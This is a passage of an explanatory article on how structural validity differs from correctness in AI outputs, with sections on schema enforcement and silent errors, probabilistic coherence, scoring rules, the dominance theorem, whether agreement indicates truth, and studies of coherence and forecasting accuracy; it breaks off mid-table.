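# Structural validity and correctness in AI outputs, beliefs, plans and world models

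## What is the difference between a valid output and a correct one?

An AI system's output is valid when it obeys a stated set of rules that a program can test without knowing the true answer. It is correct when it matches the facts or does what the user asked. Developers can now guarantee many kinds of validity, such as text in a required format, probabilities that add up to 1, plans in which every step is allowed, and simulations that neither create nor destroy energy. Nobody can guarantee correctness this way, because testing for it requires knowing the true answer. It is an open question how much forcing outputs to obey the rules makes them more accurate, and it might mostly make their errors harder to notice.

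In *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence* (December 2025), Sam Lijin gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, a photograph of a supermarket receipt and asked for its contents as JSON, a plain-text format that stores data as named fields and values. The shopper had bought 0.46 units of bananas at 0.69 per unit, for a total of 0.32. With OpenAI's structured output feature on, which forces the reply into a prescribed set of fields, the model returned valid JSON with the wrong values, a quantity of 1 and a unit price of 0.32. With the feature off, it returned the correct 0.46 and 0.69. The example illustrates how an output can be valid but incorrect, but it is weak evidence about what caused the mistake, because the second prompt also asked the model to explain its reasoning first, and Lijin's company, Boundary, makes a tool that competes with the feature.

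Every field was present and every value had the right type. The amounts are also consistent in both versions, since 1 × 0.32 is 0.32 and 0.46 × 0.69 rounds to 0.32. A bookkeeping program that checked price times quantity against the total would accept either version. A shop relying on the wrong one would record 1 unit of bananas sold instead of 0.46.

### The terms

A *constraint* is a rule that a program can check without knowing the true answer. For language models, the constraint is usually a schema, which specifies the fields a structured output must have and the type of value each may hold. A schema can also restrict the values themselves. An example in OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, limits a temperature field to numbers between −130 and 130. A reading of 400 would break this rule, but a reading of 25 would satisfy it even if the actual temperature was 15.

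An output is *valid* if it satisfies the stated constraints. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, apply three tests to data extracted from invoices and receipts. The data must parse as JSON with the expected fields, each extracted value must appear word for word in the document's text, and the net total plus taxes must equal the gross total. An extraction can pass the first test and fail the third, so calling an output "valid" means little without specifying which constraints it satisfies.

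*Correctness* depends on a standard outside the output, which people have to choose. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) compares each field exactly with an answer key, so "United States" counts as wrong where the key has "American". When a user has made a request, the standard is what the user wanted. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) had language models turn restaurant orders into JSON. One customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and a model returned an order that satisfied the schema but had avocado in both. For probabilities, correctness is a matter of degree, and a scoring rule measures how accurate they are. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not).

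A *check* tests an output against a constraint without changing the output. *Enforcement* makes the output valid. A *silent error* is an output that is valid but wrong, so checking the constraints doesn't reveal it. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, apply the term to a program that misreads a pizza order and passes on a readable but incorrect one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, apply it to intermediate results in a multi-step process. In their example, a tool that summarizes a user's interests is updated and then returns "blockchain" for someone who mostly watches local football. Whether an error is silent depends on which constraints are checked, so adding a constraint that the wrong output breaks would reveal the error.

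### Four combinations

Validity and correctness can come apart in both directions.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Well-formed JSON with a banana quantity of 0.46 | Well-formed JSON with a quantity of 1: a silent error |
| **Invalid** | The right values, with stray text around the JSON | A missing bracket and a wrong quantity: a visible failure |

The least familiar of these cases is an output that is invalid but correct. Often the only fault is in the text around the answer. Hemmer and colleagues found that models usually produced JSON that fitted the schema but often surrounded it with explanations or formatting marks, which a few lines of code can remove.

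A correct output can also be invalid, because the truth itself can break the rule. When Hemmer and colleagues relabeled two collections of real receipts, correcting whatever the constraints flagged, 3.5% of the documents in one and 4.5% in the other still failed the arithmetic tests. Most of these failures came from ambiguous commas and periods in numbers, or from discounts that the schema had no place for, but some receipts contained incorrect sums. A faithful transcription of such a receipt is invalid, and enforcing the arithmetic would make it wrong. Any argument that enforcement must help therefore has to assume that the truth satisfies the constraint.

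### How a language model produces text

A language model writes in tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At every step it takes the user's request (the prompt) plus the tokens already produced, and assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The model supplies P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, prompt) for each token tᵢ, and the probability of a whole output is the product of these terms.

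Suppose a model has just produced the field name "quantity" and a colon. In this invented example, it gives probability 0.6 to the token "1" and 0.3 to the token "0", which would be the start of 0.46. The remaining 0.1 goes to other tokens, some of which would break the format. The schema allows both "1" and "0" because each begins a number, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

Models also learn form more easily than facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow, whereas no pattern predicts an arbitrary fact such as a pet's birthday. A capable model's mistakes are therefore likely to be mostly ones that a grammar cannot catch.

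### The same gap in beliefs, plans and world models

Constraints apply to more than formatted text. A forecaster, human or machine, might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. The laws of coherence require the two numbers to add up to 100%, so a reader can see the error without waiting for tomorrow. Changing the second number to 30% removes the contradiction, but the 70% forecast will still have been a poor one if the day turns out dry.

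The typical constraint on a plan is a precondition, which must be true before a step can happen. For example, a robot must be holding a jug before it can pour from it. A plan to pick up the jug, carry it to the table and fill a glass satisfies every precondition, but it is still wrong if the guest asked for coffee and the jug contains water.

A world model is a system's representation of what states its environment can be in and how actions change them. A physical law can serve as the constraint on such a model. For example, a simulated pendulum without friction should keep the sum of its kinetic and potential energy constant as it swings. A simulation that assumes the wrong length can conserve energy perfectly while its pendulum swings at the wrong speed. Real pendulums lose mechanical energy to friction, so requiring a model of one to conserve that energy causes the same problem as the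 badly added receipt, because the rule is false of the thing being described.

### Block, repair or train

*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) sorts methods for enforcing a constraint by whether developers apply them during generation, after it, or during training.

*Blocking* removes invalid options while the system is choosing. Constrained decoding does this for text by setting the probability of any rule-breaking token to zero before each token is chosen. A planner can likewise exclude actions whose preconditions do not hold.

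*Repair* lets the system finish and then changes the result. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) describes a pipeline that needs two sorts of repair. Simple rules strip stray formatting marks from the JSON, which leaves the data untouched. When a value violates an expected range or unit, as when a layer width of 3.8 comes out as 0.38, the pipeline sends the field back to the language model with a note on the problem and asks for a new reading. This second sort changes the data, and a constraint rarely determines what the new value should be. If the items on an invoice sum to 90 and the stated total is 100, lowering the total to 90 or adding 10 to any one item would satisfy the arithmetic. The failed check is good evidence of an error, but it doesn't identify which number is wrong.

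For that reason, some systems use constraints only as checks. Hemmer and colleagues discard extractions that fail these checks. Li recommends that when a field affects safety, an ordering system stop and ask the customer instead of repairing the order automatically.

*Training* adjusts the model itself so that it produces fewer violations. It can shift all of the model's probabilities, including those of outputs that were already valid, and it normally doesn't guarantee validity. In OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a model trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time on the company's tests, and adding blocking raised that to 100%. Both figures measure only validity, and the announcement warns that the values inside the JSON may still be wrong.

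### One hundred outputs

Enforcing validity can increase the number of outputs that are valid but wrong. Suppose a system reads 100 receipts and produces 70 outputs that are valid and right, 15 that are valid but wrong, and 15 that are invalid, which the receiving program rejects. The developers then add enforcement, which makes the 15 invalid outputs valid and leaves the others unchanged. If 4 of the newly valid outputs are right and 11 are wrong, the number of valid but wrong outputs rises from 15 to 26.

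| | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 70 | 74 |
| Valid and wrong (silent errors) | 15 | 26 |
| Invalid (visible failures) | 15 | 0 |
| Right, as a share of all outputs | 70% | 74% |
| Right, as a share of usable outputs | 82% (70 of 85) | 74% (74 of 100) |

Accuracy has risen by four points, but silent errors have increased by almost three quarters, and a usable output is now less likely to be correct. "Enforcement improves accuracy" and "enforcement hides errors" are both true of this system, so researchers have to state which quantity they are reporting.

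In general, let r be the share of outputs that are valid and right, w the share valid and wrong, and i the share invalid, with r + w + i = 1. Let q be the fraction of the invalid outputs that are right once enforcement has made them valid. Enforcement changes accuracy from r to r + qi and the share of silent errors from w to w + (1 − q)i. The share of usable outputs that are right changes from r/(r + w) to r + qi, which is the average of the old share and q, weighted by the numbers of originally valid and invalid outputs. It therefore falls whenever q is below the old share. In the example, q is 4/15, or 27%, and the old share is 82%.

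The gain in accuracy is therefore almost automatic. Invalid outputs had received no credit, so as long as enforcement leaves the valid outputs alone, a single lucky success among the 15 raises accuracy.

Much depends on q, which depends on why the outputs were invalid. If the only fault was stray text around good data, enforcement should fix most of them. If the input had no right answer, q is zero. Lijin gives the example of someone submitting a photograph of an elephant to a program that reads receipts. A model that must fill in the fields will return a meaningless receipt, whereas a free-text response could have flagged the problem. OpenAI's developer guide also warns that input unrelated to the schema can lead to made-up values, and suggests instructing the model to return empty fields in such cases.

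The value of enforcement also depends on what would have happened to the 15 rejected receipts. If nobody ever looked at them again, enforcement recovered 4 that were otherwise lost. If a careful clerk would have read all 15 by hand, the system without enforcement would have ended with 85 right and 15 silent errors, compared with 74 and 26 with enforcement. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide to the equivalent feature for its Claude models, lists eliminating retries as a benefit. This saves work when a retry would only have fixed a bracket, but in other cases the retry was also a chance to recheck the content.

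In real measurements, too, a model can be more accurate than another and still make more errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined the remaining 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors. Declining to answer, like the invalid output in the receipt example, warns the user not to rely on the result.

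Ahmed and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by sorting every output into one of four groups: correct, silently wrong, unreadable, or refused. They trained a small model to write pizza orders in several notations. With JSON, it got 81.6% of orders right and 14.9% silently wrong. With a terse symbolic notation, it got slightly fewer right (79.7%) but only 8.3% silently wrong, because more of its failures were unreadable or refused, which the receiving program could detect. They argue that the silent error rate is the number that matters when a kitchen acts on the orders without review.

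## Does making beliefs coherent make them more accurate in theory?

Mathematicians have proved that any incoherent set of probabilities can be replaced with a coherent set that gets a better total accuracy score whatever happens, and there is a method for finding that set. The guarantee covers only the total score, and the improvement may be tiny.

### Dutch books

The older argument for coherence is that incoherent beliefs can lead to a guaranteed loss of money. Suppose someone thinks A has a 70% chance and not-A has a 60% chance, and will buy or sell bets at matching prices. They would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.30. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer loses 30 cents whatever happens. If the prices had added up to less than a dollar, the bookmaker could have guaranteed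 a profit by buying both tickets instead.

A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that incoherent prices always allow one. Coherent prices never do, because a single probability distribution yields all of them. Under that distribution, every combination of bets has an expected gain of zero, so no combination can lose money in every outcome.

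De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage also developed a version without a bookmaker. A player receives a dollar, announces some probabilities, and later pays back their average Brier score in dollars. Someone who announces 0.6 for X and 0.2 for not-X pays 10 cents if X is true and 50 cents if it is false. Announcing 0.7 and 0.3 would have cost 9 or 49 cents, which is one cent less whether or not X is true.

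In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, the philosopher James Joyce (1998) objected that losing money is only a practical reason to avoid incoherence and doesn't show that incoherent beliefs are less accurate. Joyce proposed measuring accuracy by how close each probability is to the truth. He argued that, by any reasonable measure, someone with incoherent beliefs could switch to coherent ones that are more accurate in every possible world.

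That argument relied on six axioms about what makes a measure reasonable. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, found two of them implausible and showed that the argument fails without them. A later proof in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) replaces the axioms with a condition on the scoring rule.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecaster who announces probability x a penalty of s(1, x) if the event happens and s(0, x) if it does not. The rule is *strictly proper* if honesty is the only way to get the lowest expected penalty. In symbols, for a forecaster who really believes p, the expected penalty

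p · s(1, x) + (1 − p) · s(0, x)

has its only minimum at x = p.

The Brier score passes this test. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and announces x, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is lowest only when x equals p. Someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is infinite if the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of zero.

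Penalizing forecasts by their plain distance from the truth can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. As Predd and colleagues point out, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for announcing 0.6 and only 0.47 for announcing 0.65. Announcing that the event is certain would reduce the expected penalty further, to 0.40.

This matters for coherence too. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and a forecaster gives each a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are coherent, and their distances from the truth add up to 4/3. A forecaster who gives all three a probability of zero is incoherent, since one of them must happen, but the distances add up to 1, so the incoherent forecast scores better under this rule whichever outcome happens.

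### The dominance theorem

Predd and colleagues studied forecasts penalized by a continuous strictly proper scoring rule, summed over all the events. They proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. They also proved that if a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every outcome.

Probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for not-A add up to 1.3, which is 0.3 too much. Subtracting half of the excess from each gives the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45.

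| Brier score | Before repair (0.7, 0.6) | After repair (0.55, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Total, if A is true | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |
| Total, if A is false | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
| A alone, if A is true | 0.09 | 0.2025 |
| A alone, if A is false | 0.49 | 0.3025 |

The total falls by 0.045 either way, so the forecaster can make this repair without knowing anything about A.

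The reason this works is geometric. A forecast is a point on a plane, with the probability of A on one axis and the probability of not-A on the other. The truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the truth. The coherent forecasts are the points on the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

With n events, the picture has n dimensions. Each possible outcome is a corner of a cube, with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that does not. De Finetti showed that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the possible corners, where the weights are the probabilities of the outcomes. These averages form a solid shape without dents or holes, called the convex hull of the corners.

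Let f be an incoherent forecast, g the closest point to it in the coherent set, and v the corner that turns out to be true. The lines from g to f and from g to v must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from g toward v would stay inside the coherent set and come closer to f, so g would not have been the closest point. It follows, by an extension of Pythagoras' theorem, that

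distance(v, f)² ≥ distance(v, g)² + distance(g, f)².

The left side is the original Brier score, and the first term on the right is the score after repair. The repair therefore lowers the score by at least the squared distance between f and g, whichever corner is true.

For other strictly proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a *Bregman divergence*. Here it measures the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for announcing one set of numbers when the real probabilities are different. The same inequality holds, so the proof is almost the same.

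The second half of the theorem is easier to explain. Because the rule is strictly proper, anyone who believes a coherent forecast expects it to get a lower penalty than any other. A rival that did at least as well in every outcome would also do at least as well on average, so no such rival exists. An incoherent forecaster can't use this reasoning. Joyce points out that their expected accuracy may depend on how they divide up the possibilities. The theorem avoids this problem by comparing scores outcome by outcome.

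The improvement can exceed the guaranteed minimum. Predd and colleagues give an example in which event E can happen only if F does, but a forecaster gives E a probability of 0.95 and F only 0.55. The nearest coherent forecast gives both events 0.75. It lowers the total squared error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if F happens without E.

### What the guarantee leaves out

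A user often cares about only one question, and the repair can make that answer worse. In the example, if A is true, the repair more than doubles the error on A, from 0.09 to 0.2025. The total error falls only because the error on not-A falls by more. On average, the repair reduces the error on A if A happens in less than 62.5% of such cases and increases it if A happens more often. That threshold is halfway between the original 0.7 and the repaired 0.55.

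The repair treats both numbers as equally suspect. If the forecaster had studied A carefully and only glanced at not-A, it would make more sense to keep the 0.7 and change the other number to 0.3. Those numbers would probably be more accurate, but if A turned out to be false, the total score would worsen from 0.65 to 0.98. As with the invoice whose items don't match its total, the contradiction doesn't show which number is wrong.

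The guaranteed gain also depends on how incoherent the forecast was. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines incoherence as the distance to the nearest coherent set, using the divergence that matches the scoring rule, and states the theorem as a guarantee that repair improves the score by at least that distance. For an event and its opposite under the Brier score, the distance is half the square of the excess, the amount by which the two probabilities sum to more than 1. An excess of 0.3 guarantees a gain of 0.045, but an excess of 0.02 guarantees only 0.0002. Because the guarantee can be this small, how much repair helps in practice has to be tested, and researchers have done so with both people and language models.

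Most of a forecast's error may have nothing to do with incoherence. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.95 and not-A a probability of 0.10, and A turns out to be false. Repairing the numbers to 0.925 and 0.075 lowers the Brier score only from 1.7125 to 1.71125, because the forecaster is still confidently wrong. Someone who gives A a probability of 1 and not-A a probability of 0 is coherent but gets the worst possible score if A is false. The theorem guarantees only that for each incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever the outcome, so an incoherent forecaster can still score better than many coherent ones.

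The proof also assumes that the repair uses a correct list of possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a soccer team a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing. These numbers are coherent because the remaining 20% can go to a draw. A program that omits draws would "repair" them to 60% and 40%. If the match is drawn, the Brier score for the two events worsens from 0.34 to 0.52. The proof doesn't apply to a draw because the program left that corner out of its coherent set. The receipts with incorrect sums had the same problem.

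### Other repairs and other scoring rules

Some obvious ways of making probabilities coherent don't guarantee that they become more accurate. One common method divides each probability by the total so that they add up to 1. If the probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for not-A, this happens to improve accuracy. But if they are 0.9 and 0.3, it gives 0.75 and 0.25, and if A is true the Brier score worsens from 0.10 to 0.125. The nearest coherent pair, 0.8 and 0.2, would have improved it to 0.08.

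A repair designed for one scoring rule can also reduce accuracy under another. For example, Hess and Levine's method for the logarithmic score changes probabilities of 0.99 for A and 0.3 for not-A to about 0.94 and 0.06, because it gives more weight to extreme probabilities. This lowers the logarithmic penalty whether A is true or false, but if A is false, it worsens the Brier score from 1.47 to 1.76. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to decide how to measure accuracy before choosing a repair.

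The theorem assumes that the scoring rule is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the penalty. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, showed that a weaker condition is enough. Each coherent forecast can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its scores in the different outcomes. If the rule has a jump, the points may leave a gap, and an incoherent forecast with a score in that gap might not lose to any coherent one. Pruss constructs a strictly proper rule that jumps where two outcomes are equally likely and leaves such a gap. Other jumps are harmless, such as an extra penalty for giving zero probability to the outcome that happens. The Brier and logarithmic scores are continuous, so this problem doesn't affect them.

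The betting argument depends on the assumption that people always price a $1 ticket at their probability of winning it. Pruss has proposed another way of setting prices that protects people with certain kinds of inconsistent beliefs from every Dutch book.

### Becoming less incoherent

People with thousands of related beliefs can't make them all coherent, but partial repairs can still improve accuracy. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) showed that, for suitable measures, moving any part of the way along the straight line to the nearest coherent forecast reduces incoherence and improves accuracy in every outcome. For example, going halfway from (0.7, 0.6) to (0.55, 0.45) gives (0.625, 0.525) and lowers the Brier score by 0.03375, which is three quarters of the gain from a full repair.

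Reducing incoherence can make beliefs less accurate, depending on how the probabilities change. Probabilities of 0.1 for A and 0.85 for not-A add up to 0.95, so they are much less incoherent than 0.7 and 0.6. But if A is true, their Brier score is worse, at 1.53 compared with 0.45. In a 2024 paper in *Synthese*, Molinari showed that this measure of incoherence equals the amount of guaranteed accuracy a person is missing out on. To conclude that less incoherent beliefs are better in general, one must also assume that missing out on less guaranteed accuracy is better, even when the actual accuracy is worse.

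In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic (2021) argues that someone who starts out incoherent and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, can become either more incoherent or less so, depending on the data. Babic concludes that ranking people by their incoherence partly ranks them by luck.

Improving accuracy can make beliefs less coherent. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Thorstad argues that beyond a certain point, changes to how people reason often make their judgments more accurate and less coherent. For example, suppose someone gives both A and not-A a probability of 0.5, then learns that A is 90% likely but forgets to update the probability of not-A. Their forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 are incoherent, but their expected Brier score has improved from 0.50 to 0.34. This is compatible with the dominance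 theorem, because making the new forecasts coherent would improve the score further. But someone who insisted on coherence at every stage might have rejected the first improvement.

### Is agreement evidence of truth?

So far, coherence has meant obeying the laws of probability. Philosophers also use the word for beliefs that support one another, such as the beliefs that a suspect was at the scene of a robbery, owned the right type of gun and deposited a large sum the next day. *Agreement* is a clearer word for this. The question is whether agreement is a reason to think the beliefs are true. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) notes that it can't be enough on its own, since the events in a well-written novel may fit together better than real events do.

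The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument that coherence makes beliefs more likely to be true in 1946. He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each could have told many different false stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had all picked the same one. The most likely explanation is that the story is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the debate since then.

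Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers. Each of two witnesses is right 40% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. If they are independent, both are right 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Each gives any particular wrong answer about 6.7% of the time, so they agree on a wrong answer 4% of the time (9 × 0.067²). In total they agree 20% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 80% of the time (0.16 / 0.20). If the second witness copies the first, they always agree but are right only 40% of the time.

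| Two witnesses, each right 40% of the time | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, errors spread evenly | 20% | 80% |
| Second copies the first half the time | 60% | 47% |
| Second always copies the first | 100% | 40% |
| Independent, but all errors fall on one popular wrong answer | 52% | 31% |

Even occasional copying removes most of the benefit. The last row shows that independence alone isn't enough. If everyone who gets the question wrong makes the same mistake, agreement makes the witnesses less likely to be right.

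Two witnesses are usually called independent if, once you know whether A is true, learning one witness's report doesn't change the probability of the other's. If E₁ and E₂ are their reports that A is true, this means that P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A) = P(E₂ | ¬A). Witnesses who are usually right will often agree even if they are independent, because each tends to report the truth.

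Lewis thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility for agreement to count. The philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing in 1985 that agreement between independent witnesses could establish the truth even if each report was worthless alone. Under the usual definitions, BonJour was wrong. Each independent report multiplies the odds on A by P(E | A) / P(E | not A), the probability of the report if A is true divided by its probability if A is false. For a worthless report this ratio is 1, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. In the example, worthless witnesses would be right 10% of the time, the same as guessing, even when they agreed.

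Some of the disagreement is over what "worthless" means. According to the Encyclopedia, William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave the claim with a probability of 50%. But with ten possible answers, a witness who is right half the time already raises the probability of an answer from 10% to 50%. When two such independent witnesses agree, they are right 90% of the time, which Lewis would have accepted.

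Michael Huemer published a version of the proof against BonJour in 1997 but later changed sides. In *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007), he argued that defenders of BonJour can reject the proof's assumptions, and in 2011 he proposed replacements. Under the new assumptions, two reports are independent if, once the first witness has reported A, the second is more likely to report A if it is true than if it is false. A report is worthless on its own if it leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does not confirm it.

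With these definitions, agreement does raise the probability of A, but so does a single report. After one report, the second witness may confirm it, which would leave A more probable than at the start, or may not, which would return A to its starting probability. The probability after one report is the average of these two possibilities, so it is higher than the starting probability. Huemer's definitions therefore make the claim true by giving each report a little of the credibility that Lewis said it needed.

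### Does more agreement mean a higher chance of truth?

Even if agreement counts as evidence, a set of beliefs that agree more strongly might not be more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that it often isn't. The Encyclopedia illustrates their point with an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly, which fit together badly. Rick then says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both can be true. The three claims fit together better than the first two, but they are less likely to all be true, because Rick could be wrong even if Jane and Carl are right.

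This argument is flawed because it ignores the reports. Rick's statement is new evidence, so we should compare the probability of the first two claims given two reports with the probability of all three claims given three reports. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson showed that the larger set can then be more probable. To use invented numbers, suppose Tweety is either a flightless animal that isn't a bird (49%), a bird that can fly (49%), a penguin (1%) or another flightless bird (1%). The speakers are independent, and each is ten times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. The chance that Jane and Carl are both right is 17% after they have spoken, and the chance that all three speakers are right is 48% after Rick has spoken too.

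Merricks (1995) replied differently in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, arguing that people want their individual beliefs to be true and don't need the whole set to be. In the Tweety example, Rick's report raises the probability that Tweety is a bird from 58% to 76%, and does the same for the claim that Tweety cannot fly.

These replies answered Klein and Warfield, but two later proofs were more damaging. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) each showed that no measure of agreement can guarantee that the set with more agreement is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent, individually credible and equally reliable across the sets compared.

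Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses pairs of sets whose ranking depends on how reliable the witnesses are. In an invented pair, each set contains three claims, with a 5% chance that all three are true before any witness speaks.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| Chance all are true after three weak reports | 17% | 15% |
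| Chance all are true after three strong reports | 61% | 65% |

A weak report is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a strong one is ten times as likely. Set 1 is more likely to be true when the reports are weak, and Set 2 when they are strong. A measure of agreement depends only on the claims and their initial probabilities, so it ranks the two sets the same way in both cases. Whichever set it ranks higher, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability.

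Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. Olsson varies the initial probability of the claim and the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable. Their agreement can change the second probability. For any coherence measure that gives different scores in different versions of this case, Olsson finds two versions where the claim is less likely to be true in the one with the higher score.

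Both proofs rule out a universal guarantee, but more coherent beliefs could still tend to be more accurate. The Encyclopedia describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which sets with more agreement were more likely to be true in most cases, for almost every established measure. It also notes that a clash between beliefs is often a good reason to reconsider them.

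## Are people with more coherent probability judgments more accurate?

People who follow the laws of probability more closely tend to be somewhat more accurate, but the link is often weak. It is strongest when researchers measure coherence and accuracy on the same questions. Researchers have improved group forecasts by giving more coherent people more weight in the average.

### Coherence and correspondence

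Psychologists evaluate people's judgments by two standards, coherence and *correspondence*. Correspondence means fitting the facts, so it is another word for correctness, or for accuracy when the judgments are probabilities. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond argued in 1996 that much of the research on judgment uses one standard or the other. He thought that whether people seem competent depends on which standard the researcher picks, as Dunwoody explains in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (2009).

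Between 1987 and 1994, George Wright and colleagues compared the coherence and accuracy of people's probability judgments on several tasks and found no consistent correlation. They concluded that knowing how coherent people are might not help predict how accurate they are.

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) think this conclusion was premature. The studies had too few participants to detect a correlation reliably. A study needs nearly 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Wright's group also scored accuracy and coherence differently. They squared accuracy errors, so errors in opposite directions added up, but averaged coherence errors, so opposite errors canceled out. Someone whose probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to 1.3 on one question and 0.7 on the next would have looked perfectly coherent.

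Later results were mixed. Collins and colleagues cite Weaver and Stewart's 2012 study of college students as evidence of a correlation, while Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, list it among studies that found a weak one. Both descriptions could be right. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, reported that their index correlated with accuracy at 0.46 for mental arithmetic and 0.68 for golf putting, but the index measured whether people treat similar cases alike and different cases differently, not whether they obey the laws of probability.

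### Superforecasters

A US intelligence research agency sponsored forecasting tournaments in which thousands of people predicted, for example, whether the UN would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. Each year the organizers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Mellers and colleagues gave five probability problems to 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 186 undergraduates.

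In one problem, 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Participants had to give the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Bayes' rule gives 7.8%, because most positive results come from the much larger group of women without cancer. An answer of 80% is incoherent because it contradicts the numbers in the problem.

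| Share within one percentage point of the right answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and urn | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did best on every problem, but those who got a problem wrong generally missed by about as much as everyone else who got it wrong. In an earlier survey, when choosing which evidence to look at, superforecasters picked a useful pair of clues 41% of the time, compared with 36% for regular forecasters and 32% for undergraduates, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

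The study shows that very accurate forecasters are also good at probability problems. It doesn't show that their forecasts are coherent, because Mellers and colleagues didn't check this. The gap also has other possible explanations. The superforecasters had higher intelligence scores than the average forecaster and had worked in teams, while the regular forecasters had worked alone and had no training in probability.

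### Repair and weighting

Someone collecting probabilities from a group can repair each person's answers to make them coherent, or use *weighting*, which gives more coherent people more influence on the group's average. The dominance theorem applies only to repair. Weighting helps only if the more coherent people are also better informed.

Suppose three people estimate the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. The third probability should equal the sum of the other two. The answers here are invented.

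| | Armstrong, Aldrin, either | After repair | Incoherence (ι) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9, 0.1, 1.0 | 0.9, 0.1, 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.5, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.173 | 0.177 |
| Cal | 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.346 | 0.031 |

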